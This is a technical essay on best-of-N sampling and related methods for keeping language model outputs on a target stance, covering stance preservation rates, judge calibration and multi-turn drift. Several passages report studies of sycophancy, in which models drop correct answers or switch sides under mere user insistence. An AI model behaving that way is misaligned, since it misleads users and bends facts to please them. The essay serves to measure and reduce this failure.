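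Best-of-N also has to sample, and a single sample can be worse than the response from greedy decoding. On the code benchmark, Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of problems with greedy decoding but only 31.8% with an average sample, so most of the gain from 128 draws only made up that difference. On the open-ended requests, sampling scored slightly higher than greedy decoding (29.2 against 26.8), so sampling may not make arguments worse.

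In a simple model where scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the winner's true quality rises by $\rho a_N$ standard deviations, compared with $a_N$ for a perfect scorer. At a correlation of 0.5, 64 draws gain 1.17 standard deviations, about as much as five draws with a perfect scorer. In this model, true quality rises more slowly than the score as $N$ grows, but with real scorers it can fall.

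### Giving difficult prompts more draws

A fixed N wastes draws on prompts where the first few candidates are already good. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, instead divide a total budget among several prompts. For K prompts and an average of B draws each, their method has four steps:

1. Draw $d$ candidates for every prompt and score them.
2. Smooth each prompt's $d$ scores into an estimate of its full score distribution.
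3. Simulate further draws from that estimate to find how much the best score should rise with one more draw, two more, and so on.
4. Assign the remaining $(B-d)K$ draws one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

Assigning draws one at a time gives the best split under these estimates, because each further draw on a prompt is expected to add no more than the one before. Raman and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one where a single draw succeeds 95% of the time and one where it succeeds 5% of the time. With 25 draws each, the expected number of successes is 1.72. If each prompt gets 10 draws first and the remaining 30 go to any prompt still without a success, the expected number rises to 1.87, because the easy prompt almost never needs more than 10 draws and the hard one can then have up to 40.

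On real prompts the gain was smaller. With five prompts and an average of 120 draws each, 90 of them used in the first step, the adaptive split had a median win rate of 54–62% against an equal split, depending on the models. Raman and colleagues describe this as competitive with a 20% larger equal budget. Their measure adds up the chances of matching each equal budget from 1 to 240 draws per prompt, and the adaptive split scored about 150. The 20% figure is probably generous, because for a single prompt ordinary best-of-120 would score about 130 against itself.

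The method needs several prompts at once. With a single prompt, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, it always spends the full budget and takes twice as long, because it draws in two rounds. Their alternative draws a first batch and then decides whether a second is worth its cost and delay. If the best candidate so far has rank $u$ among all the responses the model could give, N more draws should raise that rank by

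$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

Eight more draws raise the best rank by an average of 0.29 if it is 0.6 so far, but by only 0.03 if it is already 0.9. In simulations with 24 combinations of models and prompts, a method that uses this expected gain to decide when to stop sampling matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10% fewer generations. It would have saved 25% if it had known the ranks exactly. When the aim was to limit delay and batches of any size took equally long, the method saved almost nothing, because one large batch was already fast.

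Neither version is ideal for keeping responses on a target position. Smoothing suits reward models with continuous scores, but Raman and colleagues warn that it may fail with discrete ones, such as ratings from 0 to 10. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a response is acceptable.

A fixed standard avoids both problems. For example, a program could draw 4 candidates, stop if the judge accepts one, and otherwise draw 12 more. If a single draw is acceptable 14.7% of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, coverage is 92%, the same as for always drawing 16, but the average number of draws falls to 10.4.

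The survey also describes stopping weak candidates before the model finishes writing them. This is riskier when selecting for a position, because an argument's last sentence can change its stance.

### Training the model to imitate its winners

Another way to save computation is to train the model so that one draw resembles the best of N. The obvious approach is to fine-tune it on the winners, but Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that this gave a poor balance between high reward and staying close to the base model. They trained on the distribution of winners instead:

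1. For each training prompt, sample responses from the base model and score them. The share scoring below a given response estimates its rank, $F$.
2. Train a copy of the model, $\pi_\theta$, with reinforcement learning. It earns more reward for higher-ranked responses and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model, $\pi$.
3. After training, draw one response per prompt.

In its simplest form, the training maximises

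$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log F(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi)$$

This uses the logarithm of rank, for which best-of-N is exactly optimal. N is only a parameter in the formula, so imitating best-of-100 takes no more samples than imitating best-of-10.

Estimating $F$ is the main extra computation. On movie reviews, the estimates hardly changed after 200 samples per prompt, though even 32 gave competitive results and took 10 minutes on one processor. Taking 200 samples for each of 5,000 training prompts requires a million draws. Best-of-64 needs 63 more draws per use than the trained model, so its extra draws reach a million after about 16,000 uses, not counting the computation for training itself.

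Amini and colleagues' first task, writing positive movie reviews, is close to holding a position. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Of the fine-tuned models that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the base model, half came from variational best-of-N, more than from any other training method. On summarisation, with N = 100 and a separate reward model as judge, variational best-of-N was again the training method closest to real best-of-N. It clearly beat standard reinforcement learning at low temperatures, and their win rates were about equal at higher ones.

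Best-of-N sampling still did better in both tests than the model trained to imitate it, so imitation loses some quality. It also removes a check on the responses. Best-of-N scores every candidate, so a program can detect when none of them expresses the target position, while the trained model returns a single unscored response. Adding a scorer and drawing a few more responses would restore the check with modest extra compute.

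A best-of-N user can correct a badly worded scoring instruction and run the method again, but a trained model keeps any bias the scorer had until someone retrains it. Training also requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has closed its service to new users. Imitation training therefore makes most sense for someone who runs an open model and needs many thousands of responses on the same kind of position.

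### More samples, longer reasoning or a larger model

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) divides ways to use more computation on a response into three groups. Parallel scaling draws independent responses, as best-of-N does. Sequential scaling revises a response in steps, and internal scaling lets the model reason for longer on harder tasks. A user can also choose a larger model. The alternatives to parallel scaling all use more computation per draw, so the same total computation allows fewer draws, and each draw must be enough better to compensate.

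GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, so 16 draws from Sol cost about as much as 4 from Astra. If both models' scores have the same standard deviation, the best of the 4 Astra draws scores higher on average when Astra's mean score is more than 0.74 standard deviations above Sol's, which is the difference between $a_{16}$ and $a_4$. With 64 draws from Sol and 16 from Astra, the threshold falls to 0.58 standard deviations. An imperfect scorer lowers the threshold further, because it reduces the gain from selection but not the gain from a better average response.

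Wang and colleagues found evidence both for running more samples and for putting more into each one. On one task, agents averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Doubling the time needed to add about 3.4 points to be worthwhile, so more samples were clearly the better choice there. The researchers also grouped agents into teams of ten that shared notes, so each attempt used ten agents instead of one. The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a formal proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

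They also compared teams of the 27-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the teams cost as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, they won on four of eight tasks. Small models can therefore compete with larger ones when an exact check picks the winner. Wang and colleagues caution that without such a check, picking the best team would be a separate problem.

For a target position, if a draw is acceptable with probability $p$, a draw that uses $c$ times as much compute gives higher coverage for the same total compute when its own probability exceeds $1-(1-p)^c$. This threshold is the same at every budget. With $p = 0.147$, a model that uses four times as much compute per draw must hold the position in more than 47% of single draws. Reasoning that uses 8.7 times as much compute per draw, as in the 1,000-token example, would have to raise the rate to about 75%.

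These thresholds assume that $p$ is the same for every prompt and that the scorer makes no mistakes. On prompts where the cheap model almost never expresses the position, even a modest improvement from a larger model or longer reasoning is worth more than drawing more samples.

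## Measuring how far responses drift before selecting

Coverage depends on how often the base model already expresses the target position, so estimating this rate is useful before building a scorer or choosing N.

### Writing the target down

A target position has three parts: a proposition, a side and a strength. "Be mildly positive about fuel tax" could mean support for the present tax or for a higher one. "We should increase fuel tax: agree, but not strongly" makes it clear that the support is for a higher tax.

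The proposition should be a single declarative sentence, preferably without negation or words like "ban". Liu and colleagues noticed that models often reversed or misread positions on propositions containing such words, and sometimes mishandled a negative stance on a negative statement. Disagreement with "Casinos should be banned" could be reworded as agreement with "Casinos should be legal". The researchers didn't test whether such rewording helps, but it is easy to try.

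Strength is harder to judge because people draw the line between "agree" and "agree strongly" in different places. A short rule helps both the model and whoever labels its responses. For the fuel tax, "agree" might mean that the response favours an increase but gives serious consideration to at least one objection, and "agree strongly" that it presents the case as settled.

### Estimating the baseline

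The estimate takes four steps for each proposition:

1. Use the prompt, model and temperature planned for the best-of-N run.
2. Draw a fixed number of responses, such as 20, and keep them all.
3. Ask people to label the stance of each response without telling them the target.
4. Count the labels. The share that match the target estimates $p$, the probability that a single draw is acceptable, and $1-p$ is the baseline drift rate. The other labels show whether responses overstate the position, weaken it or reverse it.

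If $p$ is the true rate at which responses match the target, an estimate from $n$ draws has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a true rate of 15%, this is 8 percentage points with 20 draws and 3.6 with 100. Even if none of 20 responses matches, the true rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

### Nine models on 112 propositions

Liu and colleagues ran a large-scale version of this measurement, with a second call to the model in place of the human labellers. They took 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics. For each proposition and each of the five stances, a model wrote 100 arguments, or 56,000 per model. The prompt listed the stances, gave the letter of the one to argue for, and told the model not to mention the label in its argument.

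The results for each proposition form a five-by-five transition matrix $T$. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the model reads an argument written from stance $i$ as stance $j$. If every stance survived, the diagonal entries would all be 1 and the rest 0. The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average diagonal entry over all stances and propositions:

$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{112}\sum_{k=1}^{112}\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} T^{(k)}_{ii}$$

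Random guessing would give 0.2. The table shows the overall rate and the rate for each assigned stance.

| Model | Overall | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.962 | 0.599 | 0.800 | 0.168 | 0.903 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.954 | 0.505 | 0.851 | 0.161 | 0.942 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.857 | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
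| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.996 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.136 | 0.982 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.933 | 0.108 | 0.717 | 0.310 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.939 | 0.268 | 0.402 | 0.441 | 0.677 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.114 | 0.617 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.368 | 0.768 | 0.442 | 0.104 | 0.887 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.621 | 0.484 | 0.313 | 0.244 | 0.527 |

GPT-5.4 preserved strong stances almost always, but moderate ones only about one time in seven. It classified 78% of its own "Agree" arguments as "Agree strongly" and 86% of its own "Disagree" arguments as "Disagree strongly". Its overall preservation rate of 0.593 would mislead anyone who needs moderate support for a proposal, because the rate for moderate stances is much lower.

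Across all five stances, 40.7% of GPT-5.4's arguments came back with a different stance. Polarisation accounted for 32.8 percentage points of this, loss of neutrality for 5.9 and reversal for 1.8. Polarisation was the most common error in seven of the nine models, while reversal was the most common in the other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and gemma-3n-E4B. Reversals could be concentrated in a single stance. For example, Llama-4-Maverick reversed 34% of "Disagree strongly" arguments but only 2% of "Disagree" ones.

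A high rate for one stance can also come from a reader biased towards that label. A model that answered "Agree" to everything would score 1 in the "Agree" column. Llama-3.1-8B has the best result in that column, but it also labelled 38% of its "Agree strongly" arguments as "Agree".

The rates also vary widely between propositions. For GPT-5.4 and "Agree", the standard error over the 112 propositions is 0.022, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 around the mean of 0.147. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities that vary, 16 draws would include at least one argument that keeps its stance only 45% of the time, compared with 92% if every proposition had a rate of 0.147. With the same beta distribution, 64 draws would reach only 58%.

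### Drift in the writing and error in the reading

These rates combine errors in writing with errors in reading. The $p$ in the coverage formula depends only on the writing, so 0.147 may underestimate it.

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each stance. They treated the majority label as the argument's true position, and took GPT-5.4's own label from nine repeated readings.

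| Assigned stance | Written off target, of 20 | Misread by GPT-5.4, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

All 20 "Agree" arguments had already reversed, since people read them as disagreeing that AI should be abandoned. People read all 20 "Disagree" arguments as intended, but GPT-5.4 read every one as "Disagree strongly". More draws from the same prompt might eventually produce a usable "Agree" argument. The "Disagree" arguments need no improvement, and a scorer that read them as GPT-5.4 did would mark down every good candidate.

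GPT-5.4's individual readings matched the human majority 47% of the time, compared with 74% for single annotators. The human figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's vote counts towards the majority. Even so, it shows that one person's label is a noisy measure of strength. Better labels take a lot of time, since each annotator needed about four hours for the 100 arguments.

The study covers only one proposition, and it is an unusual one. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 read just 7.6% of its "Agree" arguments as taking the opposite side. The study therefore shows that both kinds of error occur, but not how common each is elsewhere.

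Someone who can't afford human labels for every response can correct a model's count statistically. Let $\theta$ be the true share of responses on target. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of on-target responses it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of off-target responses it rejects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share that the judge will accept:

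$$p_{\text{obs}} = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 14.7% of responses. If it recognises only 20% of on-target responses and wrongly accepts 2% of the others, the true on-target share is 71%. If it recognises 90% and wrongly accepts 5%, the true share is 11%. The same acceptance rate could come from a writer that rarely needs selection or one that needs a great deal of it.

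*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set labelled by both people and the judge, and recommends reporting a confidence interval with the result. For stance, the calibration set should cover the side and strength required. A single correction for all stances would fail, because GPT-5.4 read every "Agree strongly" argument in the human study correctly and every "Disagree" one incorrectly. The formula becomes unstable when $q_1 + q_0$ is close to 1, because the judge then accepts on-target and off-target responses at nearly the same rate.

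### Remedies without selection

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to raise the preservation rate, but did not test best-of-N. With GPT-4o-mini, the default rate was 0.570, and changes to the reading step made little difference. Always taking the reader's most probable label gave 0.571, and averaging five readings with the options shuffled gave 0.569. Asking the reader to choose a stance in words before picking its letter gave 0.559 based on the rates for each stance, though the paper's text reports 0.589. Two other methods changed both the writing and reading steps. Adding three worked examples gave 0.573, and reflection, in which the model compares its draft or label with the stance and revises any mismatch, gave 0.586.

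Reflection did more for GPT-5.4, especially with extra reasoning. Each row below adds one change to the row above.

| GPT-5.4 configuration | Overall | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.593 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.136 |
| Reflection | 0.613 | 0.235 | 0.699 | 0.156 |
| Reflection as an impartial third party | 0.637 | 0.298 | 0.721 | 0.244 |
| The same, with medium reasoning effort | 0.775 | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.666 |

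Without reasoning, reflection turned some overstated arguments into arguments for the opposite side, raising the share of "Agree" arguments that were reversed from 8% to 25%. Medium reasoning effort cut this share to 1% and greatly improved both moderate stances, though it made neutral ones less reliable. Because the researchers raised the reasoning effort for writer and reader together, some of the gain may come from better reading. They also didn't test reasoning without reflection.

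This result affects whether to use compute for reasoning or for more draws. The earlier example assumed the same $p$ for every proposition, and reasoning that used 8.7 times as much compute per draw had to raise $p$ from 0.147 to about 0.75 to beat extra draws. With the beta distribution above, 8.7 draws without reasoning would give only about 38% coverage. If medium effort uses about as much compute as reasoning did in that example, a single draw with reasoning, at 0.722, is the better use of compute for "Agree". The user can then apply best-of-N to the improved prompt.

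### Drift over many turns

A model's responses can start on target and drift away later in a conversation. One cause is the model's own leaning. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, had GPT-3.5 play a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The three agents debated topics such as gun violence and climate change, and regularly rated the severity of the problem from 0 to 10. The partisans moved towards the default agent's view, mostly in the first round, even when that agent was absent. Pairs of Republicans also became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme.

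To test whether the model's leaning caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers written from one partisan viewpoint. Agents with unchanged personas then drifted towards the new leaning. These models are now old, but the default agent is still a useful control. A user can ask the model for its view without assigning one, then check whether responses drift towards that view.

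A control with no assigned role also helps show whether a model holds its position because of the instruction. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models assigned to support or oppose a proposition. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutral in both roles, and some GPT models assigned to oppose became supportive. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support with no assigned role, so the instruction may have had little to do with its firmness.

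Discussion with other agents can move a position that is otherwise stable. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents firm personas, five for and five against subsidies for electric vehicles. After each of 20 rounds, every agent rated six statements, three worded for subsidies and three against, and the researchers combined the ratings into a position between −1 and +1. In a control run, the agents rated the same six statements but neither wrote nor read any messages.

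| Model | Agents still on their side after discussion | Average movement with discussion | Average movement without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Without discussion, every agent kept its side, but positions still moved. During discussion, GPT-4.1's supporters moved from an average of +0.67 to +0.91 and ended up overstating their starting position. Counting only changes of side would miss both shifts. The percentages come from three to five runs per model, too few to rank models with similar results.

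All three studies asked the agents to report their own positions. Labeling the text is a better way to check for a target position, because an agent's rating may not match the argument it writes.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, judged the responses directly. Their benchmark, SYCON Bench, includes 100 debate questions on which the model must defend an assigned stance for five turns. After each response, the simulated user says "I do not agree with your argument" and asks for the model's thoughts again, without giving a reason. GPT-4o labels each response as aligned, neutral or against. The benchmark reports the average number of turns before the model first leaves its stance (Turn of Flip) and the average number of times it switches during the conversation (Number of Flips).

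Qwen2.5-7B held its stance for 0.83 turns and flipped 2.63 times, while the 72-billion-parameter version held it for 4.90 turns and flipped 0.02 times. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, held its stance for 4.97 turns. When told to reason in the third person, as someone called Andrew, Qwen2.5-7B held its stance for 4.02 turns. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels 98% of the time on a sample from one model. But the labels record only which side a response takes, so a model can score perfectly while overstating its position at every turn.

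A user who gives reasons is a harder test. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) studied the opinions of 13 assistants on 38 topics, using the assistants' own opinions rather than assigned ones. Each assistant held five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with a simulated user. In a sample of 289 conversations judged turn by turn, only 31.5% kept the same verdict throughout. In 44.0% of conversations where the user took a side, the assistant started from a different position and ended on the user's side. Many of these assistants started neutral, so they were often adopting a view rather than abandoning one.

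Assistants that already leaned one way switched sides more often when a stronger model played the user. Claude Opus 4.6 moved 71% of them to the opposite side, while the much weaker Sabiazinho-4 moved 59%. A baseline measured with a weak model as the user may therefore underestimate drift. The baseline also needs repeated runs, because when Nogueira and colleagues ran the same conversations twice, the final verdicts matched only 79% of the time.

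Best-of-N can select a response at each turn, but each selection must be more reliable as the conversation gets longer. If each selection succeeds 92% of the time, independently of the others, all the responses in a five-turn conversation will be on target 66% of the time. The turns aren't independent, though. Keeping early responses on target might make later ones easier to keep on target, or a persistent user might make them harder, so the baseline should be measured on whole conversations.

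### When giving up a position is justified

Some changes of position are appropriate. An assistant should change its answer about a refund policy if the customer produces a newer version of the policy, but not if the customer simply insists that the policy allows something it doesn't.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure how often a model gives in to pressure separately from how often it corrects itself when given evidence. When the model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" When the first answer is wrong, the user supplies a reference note that supports the right one. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure alone and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. A test that counted every changed answer as drift would include those corrections.

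Selecting for low drift would also reward stubbornness. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task. The share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell by 54 points. Training for both keeping correct answers and correcting wrong ones worked better, but it did not remove the conflict in every case.

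Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same pattern across newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks better on a test of whether models resist users' suggestions, but it also ignored most well-supported corrections. Shapira and colleagues argue that updates should be judged by the support available at the time, so a model that follows credible evidence to a wrong answer has still updated reasonably.

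Whether this standard applies depends on the task. A debater assigned to defend a fuel tax has to keep defending it however good the objections are, though it may concede individual points. A model drafting on someone's behalf also has to keep that person's position, since only that person can decide to change it. An adviser should change its view when the evidence warrants it. A simulated survey respondent should change position about as often as a real one would, so perfect stability would be an error. Assistants that store a user's preferences need a similar balance. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model decide whether new evidence is firm enough to justify an update.

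The written target should therefore state what, if anything, may change the position. For the refund assistant, this could be "hold unless the customer provides a later version of the policy". The baseline then needs to measure both how often the assistant holds its position when the customer merely insists and how often it changes when the customer produces the later version. An advocate has no such exception, so every departure from the target counts as drift.

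## Scoring candidates by the position they express

For best-of-N to improve on the baseline, its scorer should rank on-target responses above all others. A common kind of stance classifier estimates how likely a text is to support one side. When the target position is moderate, ranking by this probability often puts the wrong response first.

### Three scores for the same candidates

Suppose a model reads each argument and assigns a probability to each of the five stances. Number the stances from 1 ("Disagree strongly") to 5 ("Agree strongly"), and let $q_j$ be the probability of stance $j$. If the target is "Agree", or stance 4, a program could use any of these scores:

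- the side score, $q_4 + q_5$, which is the probability that the argument supports the proposition
- the label score, $q_4$, which is the probability of exactly "Agree"
- the distance score, $-\sum_j q_j\,|j-4|$, which is minus the expected number of steps between the argument and the target

The table applies all three to the four fuel-tax arguments from the first section and a sarcastic fifth: "By all means raise fuel tax. Rural drivers have money to burn." The probabilities are invented.

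| Candidate | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Side | Label | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overstated | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | **0.99** | 0.09 | −0.91 |
| 2. Undecided | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −1.00 |
| 3. Mild support | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | **0.75** | **−0.25** |
| 4. Attack | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | −2.68 |
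| 5. Sarcastic | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −1.65 |

Selecting candidates by their side score also selects for overstated arguments, because an emphatic text is clearly on one side, while a mild one could be read as neutral.

Choosing by side score can greatly reduce the chance that the selected argument is on target. In the previous section, GPT-5.4 labelled 14.7% of its "Agree" arguments as on target and 78% as overstated. If those labels are correct and the side score ranks every overstated argument above the rest, the best of four is on target only 0.2% of the time, because this can happen only when none of the four is overstated. An error-free label score would choose an on-target argument from the same four candidates 47% of the time.

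The label and distance scores agree here, but they can differ when the pool has no good candidate, because the label score treats one-step and three-step errors as equally bad. Without candidate 3, the label score picks the sarcastic attack because the reader gives it a 30% chance of being "Agree". The distance score picks the overstated argument, which is almost certainly one step from the target.

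All three scores are special cases of expected loss, $\sum_j q_j L_j$, where $L_j$ is the loss from returning a response with stance $j$ instead of the target stance. The best candidate has the lowest expected loss. Liu and colleagues point out that any measure other than an exact match requires assumptions about these losses, and the right assumptions depend on the use. Someone drafting a cautious email may consider overstatement twice as bad as neutrality. If $L_5 = 2$ and the other losses equal the number of steps from the target, the undecided argument becomes the best substitute for candidate 3. In a debate, the loss might be very small for overstatement and large for a reversal.

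The program should calculate a candidate's expected distance from the target position instead of averaging the stances first. Suppose the target is "Agree" and a reader thinks an argument is equally likely to express "Agree strongly" or "Neutral". The average stance is "Agree", so the argument would count as a perfect match even though the reader has ruled that stance out. Its expected distance is one step, which correctly counts against it.

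### Getting a usable reading

Some models report the probability of each possible next token, so one reading gives all five stance probabilities. For models that don't, Liu and colleagues used the frequency of each label over repeated readings. These frequencies are coarse when there are few readings. With five, the label score can take only six values, so ties will be common.

In the first section's example, the judge was given the target and rated how well each argument matched it. It is probably safer to ask the judge what stance the argument takes, without revealing the target, and have the program calculate the match, because a judge that has been shown the target may read it into an ambiguous text. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in models, used a blind design of this kind. Three judge models independently rated each response on a five-point scale without being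 told which model wrote it or under what experimental condition. The score was the median of the three ratings, so a single outlier could not determine it. People also checked a subset of the ratings.

The labels need definitions as well. The judge prompt in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) defines them by how much of the response favours each side. An extreme label applies only if the response never mentions the opposing view, and the next label only if about 75% of the response favours one side. These definitions are easier to apply consistently than "agree" and "agree strongly", and they suit a target that requires serious consideration of an objection. But they measure the space given to each side instead of the conclusion, so an argument that spends most of its length on objections before supporting the tax would get the wrong label.

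The same prompt has a separate label for refusals. Without it, the judge might label "I can't help with that" as neutral, and best-of-N sampling could select a refusal whenever the target position was neutral.

### Combining stance with quality

A response can express the target position perfectly and still be dull, confused or wrong, so most users will want to select for quality too. One way is to add the two scores with a weight $w$ on stance:

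$$w \times \text{stance} + (1-w) \times \text{quality}$$

Another option is to discard every candidate whose stance score is below a threshold and rank the rest by quality alone. The next table compares three invented candidates, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Stance | Quality | Sum, w = 0.3 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated but vivid | 0.10 | 0.98 | **0.72** | 0.54 | 0.28 |
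| Mild support, weak evidence | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 | **0.71** |
| Mild support, good evidence | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 | **0.68** | 0.67 |

A low weight on stance lets high quality make up for the wrong position, while a high weight lets a trivial difference in stance between two acceptable arguments outweigh a large difference in quality. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 removes the overstated argument, and the one with good evidence is then selected.

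A weight of 0.5 also works here, but it may not work on the next prompt because reward scores aren't comparable between prompts. A filter avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the quality scores. A weighted sum also returns a winner even when every candidate is bad. With a filter, the program can draw more candidates or report a failure if none pass.

A weighted sum makes more sense when the user would accept a small departure from the target for a better response. It also suits minor preferences, such as a slight penalty for length among candidates that have passed the filter.

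Filtering leaves fewer candidates to choose from. With 16 draws and a 14.7% chance that each is on target, about two pass on average, and the better of two averages only 0.56 standard deviations above the mean in quality. If reasoning raises the rate to 72.2%, as in the previous section, about 12 pass and the best averages 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Improving the prompt therefore reduces the chance that no candidate passes and leaves more to choose from when selecting for quality.

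The filter will also accept some off-target responses, and these make up a larger share of the accepted responses when on-target candidates are rare. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of on-target responses and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. If 14.7% of the candidates are on target, only 76% of the accepted responses will be. If 72.2% of the candidates are on target, that share rises to 98%. Ranking the accepted responses by quality could make this problem worse if the quality scorer gives higher scores to emphatic writing.

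The quality scorer needs its own validation, because a model that recognises positions well may be poor at rating arguments. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 short arguments that people had already rated. The model extracted a claim from 97 and identified the correct side for 94. But its ratings of how strongly each argument supported that argument's side correlated with human ratings of quality at 0.089, compared with 0.720 for a small classifier trained on similar data. Strength of support isn't quite the same as quality, which may explain part of the gap, but one prompt may still not give reliable scores for both position and quality.

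### Headlines, counter-arguments and emotional replies

Researchers were selecting text by the position it expresses before chat assistants became common. In *Inference Time Style Control for Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) generated left-leaning and right-leaning headlines from the opening paragraph of a news article. They compared two ways of using the same ideology classifier. For reranking, they generated several complete headlines with BART, a small language model, and chose the one with the highest classifier score. The candidates came from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable texts at each step, so they weren't independent samples. For steering, they adjusted the model's internal state at every token to raise the classifier's score, which requires full access to the model.

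| Method | Ideology score, left | Ideology score, right | Raters saw different stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 18.6 | 19.0 | not tested |
| Reranking | 30.8 | 30.1 | 24.5% |
| Steering | 31.2 | 30.5 | 42.5% |
| Headlines by people | not tested | not tested | 60.8% |

Reranking achieved about 96% of steering's gain in the classifier's score and stayed slightly closer in content to the original headline. The methods differed much more in human ratings. For each of 80 stories, raters read a left-leaning and a right-leaning headline and said whether their stances differed. They saw a difference almost twice as often with steering. When they saw one, they correctly identified which headline leaned left and which leaned right only 53–54% of the time for both methods, barely better than guessing.

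The classifier gave the two methods nearly equal ideology scores, but people found a larger difference between them. Both methods had used that same classifier to produce the headlines, so its scores couldn't show whether readers would notice the stance. The human test also used a different set of articles, which may account for some of the disagreement.

Steering had a clearer advantage in simplifying the language of longer news summaries. Reranking, which could only choose among finished summaries, raised the classifier's score about half as much as steering did.

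Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2023), in *Conclusion-based Counter-Argument Generation*, used a sampled pool, which is closer to ordinary best-of-N. Their system read a post from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, inferred its main conclusion and sampled several counter-arguments. A stance classifier then judged each sentence of a counter-argument against the conclusion:

$$\text{score}(s_i, c) = \begin{cases} P(\text{con}) & \text{if the classifier labels the sentence con} \\ -P(\text{pro}) & \text{if it labels the sentence pro}\end{cases}$$

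Each candidate counter-argument's score, from −1 to 1, was the average of its sentences' scores, and the system chose the candidate with the highest score. Ranking raised the average score from 0.480 to 0.661 for the best version of the system and from 0.423 to 0.652 for another. Here too, the same classifier both selected the text and graded it. It was trained on pairs of claims from the debate site Kialo, and its F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.81 on Kialo to 0.70 on the Reddit data.

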